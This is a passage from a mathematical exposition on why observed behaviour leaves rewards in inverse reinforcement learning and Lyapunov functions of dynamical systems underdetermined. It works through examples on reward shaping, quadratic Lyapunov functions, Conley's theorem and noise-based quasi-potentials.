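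Some questions have the same answer under every fitting reward. Van der Laan and colleagues show that the logarithm of the policy can replace the unknown reward when we compare policies in the same environment with the same discount factor. Under the reward with v = (0, 0), starting from A, moving to B and staying there has a return of −0.33, while always staying in A has a return of −3.22. The difference of 2.89 is the same under every fitting reward because shaping shifts both returns equally. If we evaluate the same two policies with a discount factor of 0.9, the difference is 14.9 under the reward with v = (0, 0) but 22.9 under the one with v = (0, 2). Van der Laan and colleagues also derive confidence intervals for these comparisons that account for errors in the estimated policy and transition probabilities.

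The ambiguity grows if the reward can change over time, because v has a free value for every state at every step. Shehab, Tercan and Ozay (2025), in *Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning*, look for the reward that changes least often. Their algorithm starts at the deadline and works backwards, finding the longest stretch that one constant reward can explain before it allows a change. They prove that the algorithm runs in polynomial time and gives the fewest possible changes. They also look for rewards built from as few features as possible, a harder problem that they solve approximately.

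In the two-step example, if the reward can change between steps, it can be set to the logarithm of the policy at each step. This explains the shift from 79% to 60% as a change in what the agent wants. The algorithm instead selects the explanation with one constant reward and an approaching deadline. This is reasonable if goals rarely change, but the behaviour fits both explanations.

### Unvisited actions and other players

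Most of these proofs assume finitely many states and actions, all of which the observer sees. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour, 2026) extends the result to very general state and action spaces, including continuous ones, for tasks with a deadline. Two rewards produce the same distribution of paths exactly when they differ only by shaping and by changes to state–action pairs that the agent visits with probability zero. The agent takes every available action some of the time, so in a finite problem these are the pairs whose states it can't reach from where it starts.

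They also find that when the reward is a weighted sum of known features, the squared error in the estimated weights falls in proportion to 1/n, where n is the number of recorded paths. Four times as many paths therefore halve the error itself. Their measure of error excludes combinations of features that leave behaviour unchanged, since no amount of data could reveal them. They prove that no method can do much better when the environment is deterministic and the model is correct.

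When other agents are present, their behaviour is part of the environment. *Learning Rewards in Strategic Games* (Bergerault, Kone and Ramponi, 2026) studies a leader who commits to a random strategy and a follower who responds with noisy choices of the kind described above. For example, rangers might toss a coin each day to decide whether to guard site A or site B. One poacher gets 2 at an unguarded site and 0 at a guarded one, while a second gets 1 at either site, whether or not it is guarded. Both expect 1 from each site, so both visit the two sites equally often. If the rangers always guard site A, the first poacher goes to site B about 88% of the time (with λ = 1), while the second still visits both sites equally often.

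Bergerault and colleagues prove that in some games, no amount of data gathered under one fixed leader strategy lets the leader reliably choose a nearly optimal strategy. They then let the leader vary its strategy to learn about the follower. After K rounds, the leader's loss compared with its best strategy is at most of order 1/√K, apart from logarithmic factors, and they prove that no method can improve on this rate in general. The leader only needs to know enough about the follower's reward to predict the follower's responses.

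### If the noise model is wrong

All these results assume that the agent's mistakes follow the exponential rule. This assumption can't be tested from a single policy, because any policy that takes every action some of the time fits the model. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* points out that when the assumption is false, the method still returns a well-defined reward, but it may not be the agent's own.

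For instance, the agent may have habits. The entropy bonus treats all actions alike, but Adamczyk and colleagues consider agents that are penalised for departing from a default policy π₀. They show that changing the default has the same effect on behaviour as adding a term to the reward. In our formula, ln π(a|s) becomes ln(π(a|s)/π₀(a|s)), apart from a constant. Suppose the default in the example is to stay 80% of the time in both states. With v = (0, 0), the reward for moving from A then exceeds the reward for staying by 2.77 instead of 1.39, since the agent moves in spite of its habit. In B, the reward for staying exceeds the reward for moving by only 0.81 instead of 2.20. If the default is the observed policy itself, a reward of zero explains the behaviour, and the agent is acting purely out of habit.

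Observing a second agent doesn't help if it has the same habits. An observer who ignores the habits adds the same term to both agents' rewards, so the leftover equation still holds. Predictions for a new environment are also correct as long as the habits carry over, but fail if they change.

The agent may not follow the exponential rule, and observing it under a second discount factor won't always reveal this. Suppose the agent gets 1 in B and 0 in A, always aims for B, and slips 20% of the time in A and 10% of the time in B, regardless of the stakes. Its behaviour is then the same with γ = 0.5 and γ = 0.9. The equations for D and D̃ both have zero on the right and the leftover equation holds, so the observer concludes that the reward is the one with v = (0, 0), up to a constant. According to this reward, the agent likes the act of moving from A and doesn't care where it leads.

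We can see the mistake if we swap the effects of the two actions in A. From the inferred reward, we would predict that the agent still chooses the old "move" action 80% of the time, although this action now keeps it in A. The real agent would choose the other action 80% of the time and so still move to B.

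## A linear system that settles to rest: the freedom in choosing a Lyapunov function

A closed-loop system makes no choices, so the only evidence about its Lyapunov function is how it moves. Take a point in the plane whose coordinates shrink independently, x at rate 1 and y at rate 2:

ẋ = −x, ẏ = −2y.

After time t, a point that started at (x₀, y₀) is at (x₀e^(−t), y₀e^(−2t)), so every path converges to the origin. The squared distance V = x² + y² changes at the rate

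V̇ = 2x · (−x) + 2y · (−2y) = −2x² − 4y²,

which is negative everywhere except at the origin. V is therefore a Lyapunov function, and many others are easy to construct from it.

### Constants, multiples and monotone changes

Adding a constant to V doesn't affect V̇, and the convention V(0) = 0 removes this freedom. Multiplying V by a positive number multiplies V̇ by the same number. Both are special cases of replacing V with a monotone function φ(V), whose time derivative is φ′(V)V̇.

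If φ is strictly increasing, φ(V) falls along every path. Most theorems also require φ to be continuous with φ(0) = 0, so that φ(V) still shrinks to zero as the system comes to rest, and to have positive slope away from 0. For example, φ(v) = (v − 1)³ + 1 is strictly increasing but has zero slope at v = 1, so the rate of change of φ(V) is zero on the unit circle. Paths cross the circle at once, so φ(V) keeps falling, but it fails the usual test that the rate of change be negative everywhere except at rest.

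The textbook theorem for convergence from every starting point also requires the function to grow without bound far from the origin. Without some such condition, a path could escape to infinity while the function fell. The bounded function V/(1 + V) still works, because the states where it is below any level less than 1 form a bounded set. Kellett explains that this is enough for the proof.

Outside disturbances reduce the freedom to choose φ. *Nonlinear scaling of (i)ISS-Lyapunov functions* (Kellett and Wirth, 2016) gives examples of systems with inputs where a rescaled Lyapunov function no longer qualifies. For example, let ẋ = −x + u, where u is a disturbance. A standard definition requires V̇ ≤ −α(|x|) + σ(|u|), where α and σ are increasing functions and α grows without bound. The function x² qualifies, because its rate of change is −2x² + 2xu ≤ −x² + u². But when u = 0, ln(1 + x²) falls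 at a rate below 2 however large x is, so no unbounded α fits. As with rewards, the amounts matter once the definition adds something to them, here the effect of the disturbance.

### Functions that disagree about the order

The sum of two Lyapunov functions also falls along every path, and so does any weighted average of them. The Lyapunov functions of a system therefore form a convex set. A sum can be a function that is not a monotone transformation of V.

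For example, x² + 10y² is also a Lyapunov function of our system. It gives the point (2, 0) a value of 4 and the point (0, 1) a value of 10, whereas x² + y² gives them 4 and 1. The two functions order the points differently, so neither is a monotone reparametrization of the other. Their weighted average x² + 4y² ranks the points equally. The system's behaviour doesn't determine how to rank the two points, because no path passes through both.

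### A bowl that some paths climb

Being positive away from rest isn't enough to make a function fall. Consider the family

V = x² + 2bxy + y².

It is positive everywhere except at the origin when |b| < 1, and its graph is then a bowl with elliptical contours. Its rate of change is

V̇ = −2x² − 6bxy − 4y²,

which is negative everywhere except at the origin only if (3b)² < 2 · 4, or |b| < √8/3 ≈ 0.943. When |b| equals √8/3, the rate is zero along one line, but paths cross this line at once, so V still falls.

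With b = 0.97, the bowl is a narrow valley whose floor runs close to the line y = −x. The point (1, −0.73) is near the floor, with V ≈ 0.117. As the system moves towards the origin, y shrinks faster than x and the path climbs the side of the valley. A quarter of a time unit later, V has risen to about 0.134, even though the system is closer to the origin. The system still converges, but this V can't be used to prove it.

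For a general quadratic function ax² + 2bxy + cy², the same calculation gives the conditions a > 0, c > 0 and 9b² < 8ac. So even among quadratic functions, two numbers remain free after we fix the scale.

### Choose a cost and add it up

The Lyapunov equation gives a systematic way to find these quadratic functions. Write the state as a column vector z and the system as ż = Az. If V = zᵀPz for a symmetric matrix P, then V̇ = zᵀ(AᵀP + PA)z, so we choose a symmetric matrix Q and solve

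AᵀP + PA = −Q.

A symmetric matrix Q is positive definite if zᵀQz is positive for every nonzero z. Lyapunov proved that for a stable linear system, each positive definite Q gives a positive definite P, and this P is unique. In our example, A is diagonal with entries −1 and −2, so the equation can be solved one entry at a time:

P₁₁ = Q₁₁/2, P₁₂ = Q₁₂/3, P₂₂ = Q₂₂/4.

If Q is the identity matrix, V = x²/2 + y²/4. Choosing a positive definite P first and computing Q from it doesn't always give a positive definite Q. The valley with b = 0.97 has a positive definite P, but its Q has diagonal entries of 2 and 4 and off-diagonal entries of 2.91, so the determinant of Q is 8 − 2.91² ≈ −0.47 and Q isn't positive definite.

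We can also read Q as a running cost. If the system pays zᵀQz per unit of time, the total it still has to pay from a given state is exactly zᵀPz. With the identity matrix, the cost is x² + y², and the total from (x, y) is

∫₀^∞ (x²e^(−2t) + y²e^(−4t)) dt = x²/2 + y²/4.

The slower coordinate gets the larger coefficient because its cost takes longer to die away.

Massera's integral is the nonlinear version of this. Its running cost depends only on the distance from rest, so it gives many Lyapunov functions but not all of them. For example, the Lyapunov function x² + 10y² has running cost 2x² + 40y², which is 2 at (1, 0) and 40 at (0, 1), although both points are at distance 1 from rest.

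In *Physics-Informed Neural Network Lyapunov Functions*, Liu, Meng and colleagues (2023) allow the cost ω to be any continuous function of the state that is positive except at rest and stays above some positive number far from rest. The total future cost must also be finite for starting states near rest and shrink to zero as the starting state approaches rest. They prove that this total is then the only continuous function V with V(0) = 0 that falls at the rate ω, in a generalized sense that allows V to have corners. As in discrete time, the rate at which V falls is a running cost, so choosing a Lyapunov function amounts to choosing a cost.

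If p and q are states on different paths and neither is at rest, we can choose the cost so that either one has the larger value of V. Raising the cost in a small region around p that the path from q never enters raises V(p) without affecting V(q), and a large enough increase makes V(p) larger than V(q). Raising the cost around q in the same way can make V(q) larger instead.

Doubling V doubles the cost, and adding two Lyapunov functions adds their costs. Replacing V by φ(V) multiplies the cost by φ′(V), which is the same at all states with the same value of V.

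The cost must shrink fast enough for its total to be finite. Liu and colleagues give the example ẋ = −x³, which slows down so much near rest that a cost of x² adds up to infinity from every starting point except x = 0. A cost of |x|^(5/2) shrinks faster, and its total is V = 2√|x|.

### Zubov's function and the edge of the basin

If only some states converge, the total cost grows to infinity towards the edge of the basin of attraction. Vladimir Zubov's method rescales it to a function that approaches 1 there instead. If V is the total for a cost ω, then W = 1 − e^(−V) satisfies

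Ẇ = −ω(1 − W).

For example, the system ẋ = −x + x³ converges to 0 from any start between −1 and 1, and moves away from 0 if it starts outside that range. With a cost of 2x², the total cost is V = −ln(1 − x²), which becomes infinite at ±1, and Zubov's function is W = x². Doubling the cost gives W = 1 − (1 − x²)². The two versions of W differ inside the basin, but both reach 1 exactly at its edge. The system determines the basin, but we can choose the cost, and according to Kellett this freedom has made the method useful in many cases.

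The formula 1 − e^(−V) is one choice from a family of rescalings that Liu and colleagues allow, all rising from 0 to 1, which includes tanh V. They train neural networks to satisfy the corresponding equation, because the usual requirement, that V only has to fall, doesn't locate the edge of the basin. A trained network satisfies the equation only approximately, so they use automated logic solvers to check that its output falls. An approximate solution can pass this test because a function that falls at slightly the wrong rate is the exact total for a slightly different cost.

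### Prescribing how fast the function falls

We could try to make V more definite by prescribing its rate of fall. In 1999, Grüne, Sontag and Wirth, in *Asymptotic stability equals exponential stability, and ISS equals finite energy gain*, showed how to rescale a Lyapunov function so that the result W satisfies Ẇ ≤ −W. In each unit of time, W then shrinks at least by the factor e. If V̇ ≤ −a(V) for some positive function a, they set W = ρ(V), where

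ρ(v) = exp(−∫ᵥ¹ dτ/a(τ)).

The slope of ρ is ρ/a, so Ẇ = ρ′(V)V̇ ≤ −ρ(V) = −W. For V = x² + y² in our system, V̇ ≤ −2V. We can therefore take a(τ) = 2τ, which gives ρ(v) = √v, and W is the ordinary distance from the origin. (Grüne and colleagues choose a smaller a near zero, to make W smooth at rest as well.)

The condition Ẇ ≤ −W leaves a lot of freedom. For example, the same recipe turns x² + 10y² into √(x² + 10y²), which also satisfies it. Requiring Ẇ = −W is stricter. Distance doesn't meet this requirement because it falls twice as fast on the y-axis as on the x-axis, and no monotone change φ can correct this. At (1, 0) and (0, 1), V = x² + y² has the same value but falls at rates 2 and 4, and applying φ multiplies both rates by the same number.

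Grüne and colleagues describe a different construction that does give an exact rate if we can also follow every path backwards for all time. Choose a curve around the origin that every path crosses once, such as the unit circle. Let t be the time a state takes to reach the curve, counted as negative if it has already passed it, and define W = e^t. One unit of time later the state is one unit closer to its crossing, so W has shrunk by exactly the factor e. In our system, this means solving x²/W² + y²/W⁴ = 1, which gives

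W² = ½(x² + √(x⁴ + 4y²)).

If we choose the ellipse x² + 25y² = 1 instead of the circle, the 4 under the root becomes 100. Both functions fall at exactly the prescribed rate. With the circle, W² is 4 at (2, 0) and 1 at (0, 1), but with the ellipse it is 4 and 5, so the order of the two points reverses. An exact rate determines how W changes along each path once we know its value at one point of that path, but it doesn't determine how values on different paths compare.

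The remaining freedom is the shape of the curve on which W equals 1. In *Differential topology of the spaces of asymptotically stable vector fields* (2025), Kvalheim studies a related question for the set of all systems that converge to the origin from every starting point. He maps each smooth Lyapunov function V to the set where V ≤ 1, and proves that the functions that share any one such set form a space with no gaps or holes of any kind. The result holds in every dimension except 4 and 5. For a single fixed system, the absence of gaps is easier to see, because weighted averages connect any two of its Lyapunov functions.

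Requiring smoothness at rest, in addition to an exact rate, reduces the freedom sharply. *Generic Properties of Koopman Eigenfunctions for Stable Fixed Points and Periodic Orbits* (2020) shows that a sufficiently smooth function can shrink at an exact rate only if that rate is a whole-number combination of the system's own rates, here 1 and 2. A Lyapunov function must also be positive. On the y-axis, a function with exact rate μ is a multiple of |y|^(μ/2), which is smooth only if μ/2 is an even number. The lowest possible rate is therefore 4, and the infinitely smooth functions that have it are

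ax⁴ + bx²y + cy², with a > 0, c > 0 and b² < 4ac.

Instead of a free number for every path, we now have three free numbers, or two after fixing the scale.

In some cases, requiring smoothness determines the function up to scale. Kvalheim and Revzen (2019), in *Existence and uniqueness of global Koopman eigenfunctions for stable fixed points*, prove this for certain functions with a nonzero slope at the rest point. They also show that uniqueness can fail if the function isn't smooth enough or if the decay rates are related in certain ways. It fails in our system because one rate (2) is twice the other (1), so y and y + x² both shrink as e^(−2t). Neither is a Lyapunov function, because each has a nonzero slope at the rest point and is therefore negative on one side of it.

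### What the rate says about the state

The state need not approach rest at the rate prescribed for V. Grüne and colleagues note that for ẋ = −x³, the function e^(−1/(2x²)) decays exponentially at rate 1. If x starts at 1, then after 100 units of time this function has shrunk by a factor of e¹⁰⁰, but x is still about 0.07.

In *Necessary and Sufficient Structural Conditions for the Validity of Lyapunov-Type Exponential Stability*, Guo, Tie and Quan (2026) ask when exponential decay of V proves exponential decay of the state without any other information about the system. They show that the answer depends only on the smallest and largest values V takes at each distance from rest. One necessary condition is that the ratio of the largest to the smallest stays bounded.

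The exact-rate function W we built from the unit circle fails this condition. At a small distance r from the origin, W is r on the x-axis but √r on the y-axis, and the ratio of the second value to the first, 1/√r, grows without limit as r shrinks. At (0, 0.0001), for example, W is 0.01. If we knew only that W falls at rate 1, we couldn't rule out that the state will be at (0.009, 0) a tenth of a time unit later, 90 times further from rest. The distance √(x² + y²) falls at uneven rates, but it directly proves that the state converges exponentially.

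Jagt and Peet (2026), in *Lyapunov Functions can Exactly Quantify Rate Performance of Nonlinear Differential Equations*, tie V to the state from the start. They first fix a measure α of the state's size and a type of decay. For exponential decay, they prove that the size of the state after time t is at most Me^(−kt) times its original size, from every start, exactly when some function V satisfies

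α/M ≤ V ≤ α

and falls at least at the rate kV. In our system, with distance as the measure, the largest possible k is 1, because a point on the x-axis approaches at exactly that rate.

This rate is achievable with M = 1. The two bounds on V then coincide, so V must be the distance itself. If we allow M = 2, V can be any function between half the distance and the distance that falls fast enough, such as √(x² + y²/4). We could also keep M = 1 and measure size by √(x² + 10y²), which is then the only possible V. Fixing the measure can therefore single out one Lyapunov function, but the system doesn't determine the measure. Jagt and Peet acknowledge that neither the measure nor the type of decay is unique. For instance, they note that we can describe exponential decay equally well with the fourth power of distance and four times the rate.

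Other types of decay suit other systems. For ẋ = −x³, the function V = x² satisfies V̇ = −2V². This fits what Jagt and Peet call rational decay, where the required rate of decrease is proportional to V².

### One function for several systems

Another way to narrow the class is to require the same V to fall in more than one system. Suppose that in a second system y pushes x away from zero before both settle down:

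ẋ = −x + 6y, ẏ = −2y.

The function x² + y² is no longer a Lyapunov function, because at (1, 1) it rises at the rate 2 · 5 − 4 = 6, and its monotone reparametrizations rise there too. But x² + 10y² changes at the rate −2x² + 12xy − 40y², which is negative everywhere except at the origin, so it works for both systems. More generally, x² + cy² works for both for any c > 4.5.

Two stable systems may have no common Lyapunov function. Jongeneel (2025), in *Asymptotic stability equals exponential stability*, gives an example in which the first system is ẋ = −x, ẏ = −y + 10x and the second is ẋ = −x + 10y, ẏ = −y. Their average is ẋ = −x + 5y, ẏ = −y + 5x, under which a nonzero point on the line x = y moves away from the origin at rate 4. A smooth Lyapunov function for both systems would also be one for their average, which has none because it is unstable.

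King and Nathanson, in *On the existence of a common quadratic Lyapunov function*, give a new proof of a theorem that provides a simple test for two stable matrices A and B whose difference has rank one. The two linear systems share a quadratic Lyapunov function exactly when the product AB has no real negative eigenvalue. The matrices in our first pair differ only in the entry that pushes x, so the theorem applies. The eigenvalues of AB are 1 and 4 even if the push is made stronger, so the two systems share a quadratic Lyapunov function.

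If finitely many linear systems share a quadratic Lyapunov function, they share many that aren't multiples of one another. *Gradient algorithms for finding common Lyapunov functions* notes that the set of matrices P that work has a nonempty interior. P must satisfy a strict inequality for each system, and a small enough change to P preserves all of them.

The same argument works for nonlinear systems and functions. If a smooth common V has a negative rate of change in each system away from rest, we can add a small smooth bump to it around some state away from rest. Within the bump's region, V falls in each system at or above some positive minimum rate. With finitely many systems, the smallest of these minimums is positive, so if the bump is low enough, the new function also falls in every system. It ranks the state at the top of the bump above others that V ranked equal to it, so it isn't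 a monotone reparametrization of V. We saw that a second noisy agent can determine a reward up to a constant, but there each policy supplied equations, which a small change to the reward would break.

With infinitely many systems, there may be no smallest margin left. For example, take the spirals

ẋ = −x − sy, ẏ = −y + sx,

which circle the origin at speed s as they approach it. The function x² + y² falls in all of them at the rate 2(x² + y²). If the list contains only the speed s = 10, then x² + cy² works for c between about 0.82 and 1.22. Adding s = 100 narrows the range to between 0.98 and 1.02, and no finite list of speeds closes it. If the list includes every speed in both directions, a smooth common V can't vary along any circle, because a fast enough spiral would carry the state uphill. Every such V is then a monotone reparametrization of x² + y². No further system can remove this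 last freedom without also ruling out x² + y² itself.

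## A system with two resting points, without noise and with it

The linear system had a single resting point, and every Lyapunov function ranked it lowest. When a system can settle in more than one place, its Lyapunov functions can disagree about which place is lower. A simple example is a point that moves along a line with velocity

ẋ = x − x³.

The velocity is zero at −1, 0 and +1. It is positive between 0 and 1 and negative beyond 1, so every positive starting point moves towards +1, and by symmetry every negative one moves towards −1. A point at exactly 0 stays there, but the slightest push sends it towards −1 or +1, so 0 is the boundary between the two basins.

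The function

U = x⁴/4 − x²/2

has slope x³ − x, so ẋ = −U′(x). Along a path, U changes at the rate −(x − x³)², which is negative except at the three resting points. The graph of U has two equally deep valleys, with U = −0.25 at −1 and +1, and a hump between them at 0, where U = 0.

### Deepening one valley

Let W equal U for x ≤ 0 and 5U for x ≥ 0. Each piece falls along the paths on its own side, and no path crosses 0. U and its slope are both zero at 0, so the pieces join without a jump or a corner, and W is a continuously differentiable Lyapunov function. Its value is −0.25 at −1 and −1.25 at +1. Multiplying U by 5 on the left instead reverses the order, so convergence alone doesn't show which resting point is lower, or by how much.

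The second derivative of W jumps from −1 to −5 at 0. We can avoid this jump by applying an infinitely smooth increasing function to U on the right that leaves values above −0.05 unchanged and stretches only the lower ones. The result is infinitely smooth, and we can give it any value below −0.05 at +1.

In general, we can replace a Lyapunov function V by φ₁(V) in one basin and φ₂(V) in another, where φ₁ and φ₂ are continuous and strictly increasing, as long as φ₁(V) = φ₂(V) on the boundary between the basins. On the line, the boundary is one point, so this requires only φ₁(0) = φ₂(0). This freedom is in addition to those within a single basin.

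A larger boundary restricts the choice more. Suppose the point also has a second coordinate with ẏ = −y, and take V = U + y²/2. The boundary is now the y-axis, where V takes every value from 0 up, so φ₁ and φ₂ must agree on all of them. We can no longer multiply V by 5 on the right, because (0, 1) would then have the value 0.5 from the left and 2.5 from the right. But V is negative only away from the boundary, so we can still stretch its negative values on one side to make that valley deeper.

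### Which comparisons the paths settle

Every continuous Lyapunov function must be higher at 0 than at both −1 and +1, because points just beside 0 travel to one or the other.

De Leo and Yorke (2024), in *Streams and Graphs of Dynamical Systems*, present a 1963 theorem by Auslander that identifies all such comparisons. We call y downstream of x if the pair (x, y) belongs to the smallest relation that includes every pair of states with a path from the first to the second, contains the limits of its own pairs, and is transitive (if it contains (x, y) and (y, z), it also contains (x, z)). Some continuous function that never rises along a path ranks y above x if and only if y is not downstream of x.

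In our system, neither −1 nor +1 is downstream of the other, so some functions rank −1 higher and others rank +1 higher. Auslander's functions may stay constant along some paths, but adding a small enough multiple of U makes them strictly decrease without changing how they rank the two points.

One state can be downstream of another even when no path connects them. De Leo and Yorke give the example ẋ = |sin πx| on the interval from 0 to 2, where all motion is to the right and the resting points are 0, 1 and 2. A point that starts at 0.5 approaches 1 but never passes it, while points just beyond 1 go on to 2. A Lyapunov function must therefore be higher at 0.5 than at 1 and higher at 1 than at 2, so it must also be higher at 0.5 than at 2.

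### Conley's theorem

Charles Conley extended Lyapunov functions to systems that may never come to rest. His theorem uses a loose notion of return called chain recurrence. A state is chain recurrent if we can get back to it by following the system's motion with occasional small jumps, however small the jumps must be and however long we must wait between them. Resting points and states on closed loops are chain recurrent. Two chain recurrent states belong to the same component if we can get from each to the other in this way.

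A complete Lyapunov function is continuous and falls strictly along every path outside the chain recurrent set. It is constant on each component of that set, with a different value on each. *Recurrent sets and Lyapunov functions*, a survey by Bernardi, Sensi and Wiseman (2026), describes Conley's theorem that every continuous flow on a compact metric space has such a function.

The theorem applies to our system on the interval from −1 to +1, where the components are the three resting points. U has the same value at −1 and +1, so it isn't a complete Lyapunov function, but the lopsided W is. The definition in *On linearly ordered sets of chain components* (2025) requires an upstream component to have a higher value than a downstream one, so 0 has the highest value of the three. The definition also requires −1 and +1 to have different values but leaves open which is lower.

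In Conley's proof, an arbitrary numbering decides the matter. Franks (2017), in *Notes on Chain Recurrence and Lyapunonv Functions*, gives the proof for systems in discrete time, and the same idea works for flows. An attractor is a set that draws in all nearby states, and its repeller consists of the states whose paths don't approach it. For each attractor, Conley builds a function that is 0 on the attractor and 1 on the repeller, and that falls along the paths in between. Apart from the empty set and the whole interval, our system has three attractors:

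| Attractor | Repeller | Value at −1 | Value at 0 | Value at +1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | From 0 to +1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| +1 | From −1 to 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| −1 and +1 together | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

The proof adds these functions with weights 2/3, 2/9 and 2/27, in the order we listed the attractors. The sum is 6/27 at −1, 26/27 at 0 and 18/27 at +1, so it is lowest at −1. If we swap the first two rows, it is lowest at +1 instead.

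We can also choose how fast a complete Lyapunov function falls on any compact set outside the chain recurrent set, as Giesl, Hafstein and Suhr prove in *Existence of complete Lyapunov functions with prescribed orbital derivative* (2022). In our system, a point takes about 3.02 units of time to go from 0.1 to 0.9, and just as long to go from −0.1 to −0.9. If we prescribe a rate of 1 on the left and 5 on the right, the function falls by about 3.02 on the left stretch and 15.1 on the right.

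Conley requires a complete Lyapunov function to be constant on each component, so it can stay constant along motion where another Lyapunov function would fall. Bernardi and colleagues describe a circle on which the points of one arc rest and all other points move clockwise. Small jumps can carry a point across the arc, so the whole circle is one component and a complete Lyapunov function is constant on it. But another Lyapunov function falls along the moving part and climbs back along the arc, where nothing moves. Under a stricter definition of recurrence, which requires the sum of the jumps to be small, only the points of the arc are recurrent. De Leo and Yorke prove that these definitions agree when the paths end up in a compact region and Auslander's relation has only countably many components, of which our system has three.

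### Noise of known strength

Random pushes sometimes carry the point over the hump, which lets an observer compare the two valleys. Let

ẋ = −U′(x) + √(2ε) · (white noise),

where ε is the strength of the noise. In the long run, the probability p(x) of finding the point near x stops changing, and there is no net flow of probability across any position. The drift contributes a flow of −U′p and the noise one of −εp′. These add up to zero, so p′/p = −U′/ε, and therefore

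p(x) is proportional to exp(−U(x)/ε), and U(x) = −ε ln p(x) + a constant.

If we know ε, the long-run frequencies determine U up to a constant. With the lopsided function W in place of U and ε = 0.25, the peak at +1 would be e^((−0.25 + 1.25)/0.25) = e⁴ ≈ 55 times as high as the one at −1, but the true peaks are equally high. As with noisy agents, an observer who doesn't know ε can find only the ratio U/ε.

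Nolting and Abbott (2015), in *Balls, cups, and quasi-potentials*, use the same formula, with σ² in place of 2ε, to compare the low- and high-phosphorus stable states of a model lake. After a small disturbance, the lake returns faster to the low-phosphorus state, at a rate of 0.899 compared with 0.797. Ecologists often take a faster return as a sign of greater stability, but the return rate depends only on the shape of a valley in U near its lowest point, not on the valley's depth. U is 0.011 at the low-phosphorus state and 0 at the high-phosphorus state, so with σ = 0.2, the long-run density is about e^0.55, or 1.7, times as high at the high-phosphorus state. In a simulation, the lake also spent more time near that state.

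The comparison requires waiting for crossings. Nolting and Abbott give a standard approximation for the average time these take when the noise is weak. For our system it is

(2π/√2) · e^(1/(4ε)).

With ε = 0.05, the point takes about 660 units of time on average to get from −1 to +1. With ε = 0.01, it takes about 3 × 10¹¹. An observer who never sees a crossing can work out the shape of a valley around its lowest point but not its depth relative to the other valley, even though weak noise determines the relative depths in principle.

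### Quasi-potentials

Every system on a line moves down the slope of some function, but Nolting and Abbott note that with more than one variable, systems almost never do. Mark Freidlin and Alexander Wentzell's quasi-potential extends the idea to these systems. It measures how hard the noise has to push, at a minimum, to get the system from its attractor to a given state. Mou, Qi and colleagues (2025), in *Quasi-potential of stationary and quasi-stationary densities*, define it as the smallest possible value of

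¼ ∫ (φ̇ − b)ᵀA⁻¹(φ̇ − b) dt

over all paths φ that lead from the attractor to the state. Here b is the velocity without noise, and the matrix A gives the relative strength of the noise in each direction. Following the system's own motion costs nothing, because then φ̇ = b.

In our system with A = 1, we can find the minimum by rearranging the square:

¼(φ̇ − b)² = ¼(φ̇ + b)² − bφ̇.

Since b = −U′, the last term adds up to U(end) − U(start) for every path. The total is lowest when the first term is zero, which happens when φ̇ = −b, so the path up with the lowest total is the path down in reverse. For the climb from −1 to the top of the hump, that total is 0.25. From there the point can roll down to +1 without adding to it. The lowest total starting from −1 is therefore 0.25 for every endpoint between 0 and 1, and because it is constant there, it isn't a Lyapunov function on that stretch.

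Nolting and Abbott therefore measure the cost from each stable resting point separately, use each result in its own basin, and add constants so that the two agree at the lowest crossing between the basins. For our system this gives U + 0.25. W also had pieces that met at the boundary, but we could choose the scale of each piece, whereas here the noise sets the scale on both sides.

The paper applies the method to a model of algae and the plankton that eat them, in which equally strong noise affects both populations. The model has two stable states, A and B, and return rates suggest that B is more stable. The quasi-potential (halved, to match U when the system follows a slope) is 0 at A, 0.006 at B and 0.007 at the crossing between them, so the system needs only a slight push to leave B. In one simulation, it spent 87% of its time in A's basin.

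Wherever the quasi-potential V is smooth, it satisfies the equation

∇VᵀA∇V + b · ∇V = 0,

where ∇V is the vector of slopes of V. Without noise, V changes at the rate b · ∇V = −∇VᵀA∇V, which is never positive. On the line with A = 1, the equation becomes V′(V′ − U′) = 0, so at each point V is either flat or has the same slope as U. Bernardi and colleagues show that if we replace the equals sign in an equation of this type with ≤, every smooth solution is a function that never rises along a path. V′ can then lie anywhere between 0 and U′. For example, W/5 satisfies the inequality, with slope U′/5 on the left and U′ on the right.

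On the line, the equation gives V′ = U′/A wherever V isn't flat, so the answer depends on the noise. If the noise has a variance of 1 on the left but only ⅕ on the right, the quasi-potential is W, apart from a constant. The lopsided function is then the correct one, because the weaker noise pushes the point out of the right-hand valley less often. The quasi-potential gives only the exponential part of the density, though. Under the usual (Itô) reading, the density also has a factor of 1/A, so with ε = 0.25 the peak at +1 would be about 5 · 55 = 275 times as high as the one at −1.

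Noise can also change the order of states within a basin. For the linear system ẋ = −x, ẏ = −2y, equal noise in both directions gives V = x²/2 + y², which is 2 at (2, 0) and 1 at (0, 1). If the noise in y has a quarter of the variance, V becomes x²/2 + 4y², which is still 2 at (2, 0) but 4 at (0, 1). So two observers who agree on how the system moves without noise can rank its states differently if they assume different noise.

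### Following the slope in a given metric

Without noise, we can make U unique up to a constant by requiring the system to move down the slope of V at a speed equal to the slope. On the line this means V′ = −ẋ = x³ − x, so V is U plus a constant. W fails because the system would have to move five times as fast on the right. With more variables, the requirement becomes ẋ = −∇V. A V that satisfies this may not exist, but if it does, it is unique up to a constant.

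As we saw with ẋ = −x, the same system can be steepest descent on a different function under a different metric. If a small step dx at position x has squared length g(x)dx², steepest descent on V has velocity −V′/g. With g equal to 1 on the left and 5 on the right, our system is steepest descent on W.

Bárta, Chill and Fašangová (2012), in *Every ordinary differential equation with a strict Lyapunov function is a gradient system*, supply the proof that such a metric always exists away from the resting points. They require only that the Lyapunov function V be continuously differentiable, with a negative rate of change wherever the system moves. In a later paper, Bárta, in *Every evolution equation with a strict Lyapunov function is a gradient system*, extends the result to infinitely many dimensions using the same construction:

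- At each moving state, take the direction of motion and the directions along which V doesn't change. Together they span the space, because V does change in the direction of motion.
- Make the direction of motion perpendicular to all the others.
- Set the squared length of the velocity equal to the rate at which V falls.
- Measure lengths and angles among the remaining directions in any way that varies continuously from state to state.

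The system's velocity is then minus the gradient of V. On a line there are no remaining directions, so V determines the metric, which is g = V′/U′. With more variables, V alone doesn't determine the metric, because the last step leaves a choice. The linear system is steepest descent on x² + 10y² if, for example, a step (dx, dy) has squared length 2dx² + 10dy².

The two valleys can still have different depths if we also require the metric to be continuous at the resting points. This requirement excludes W, because its metric would have to jump from 1 to 5 at 0. But it allows the infinitely smooth version, which leaves U unchanged near 0 and has a continuous metric everywhere.

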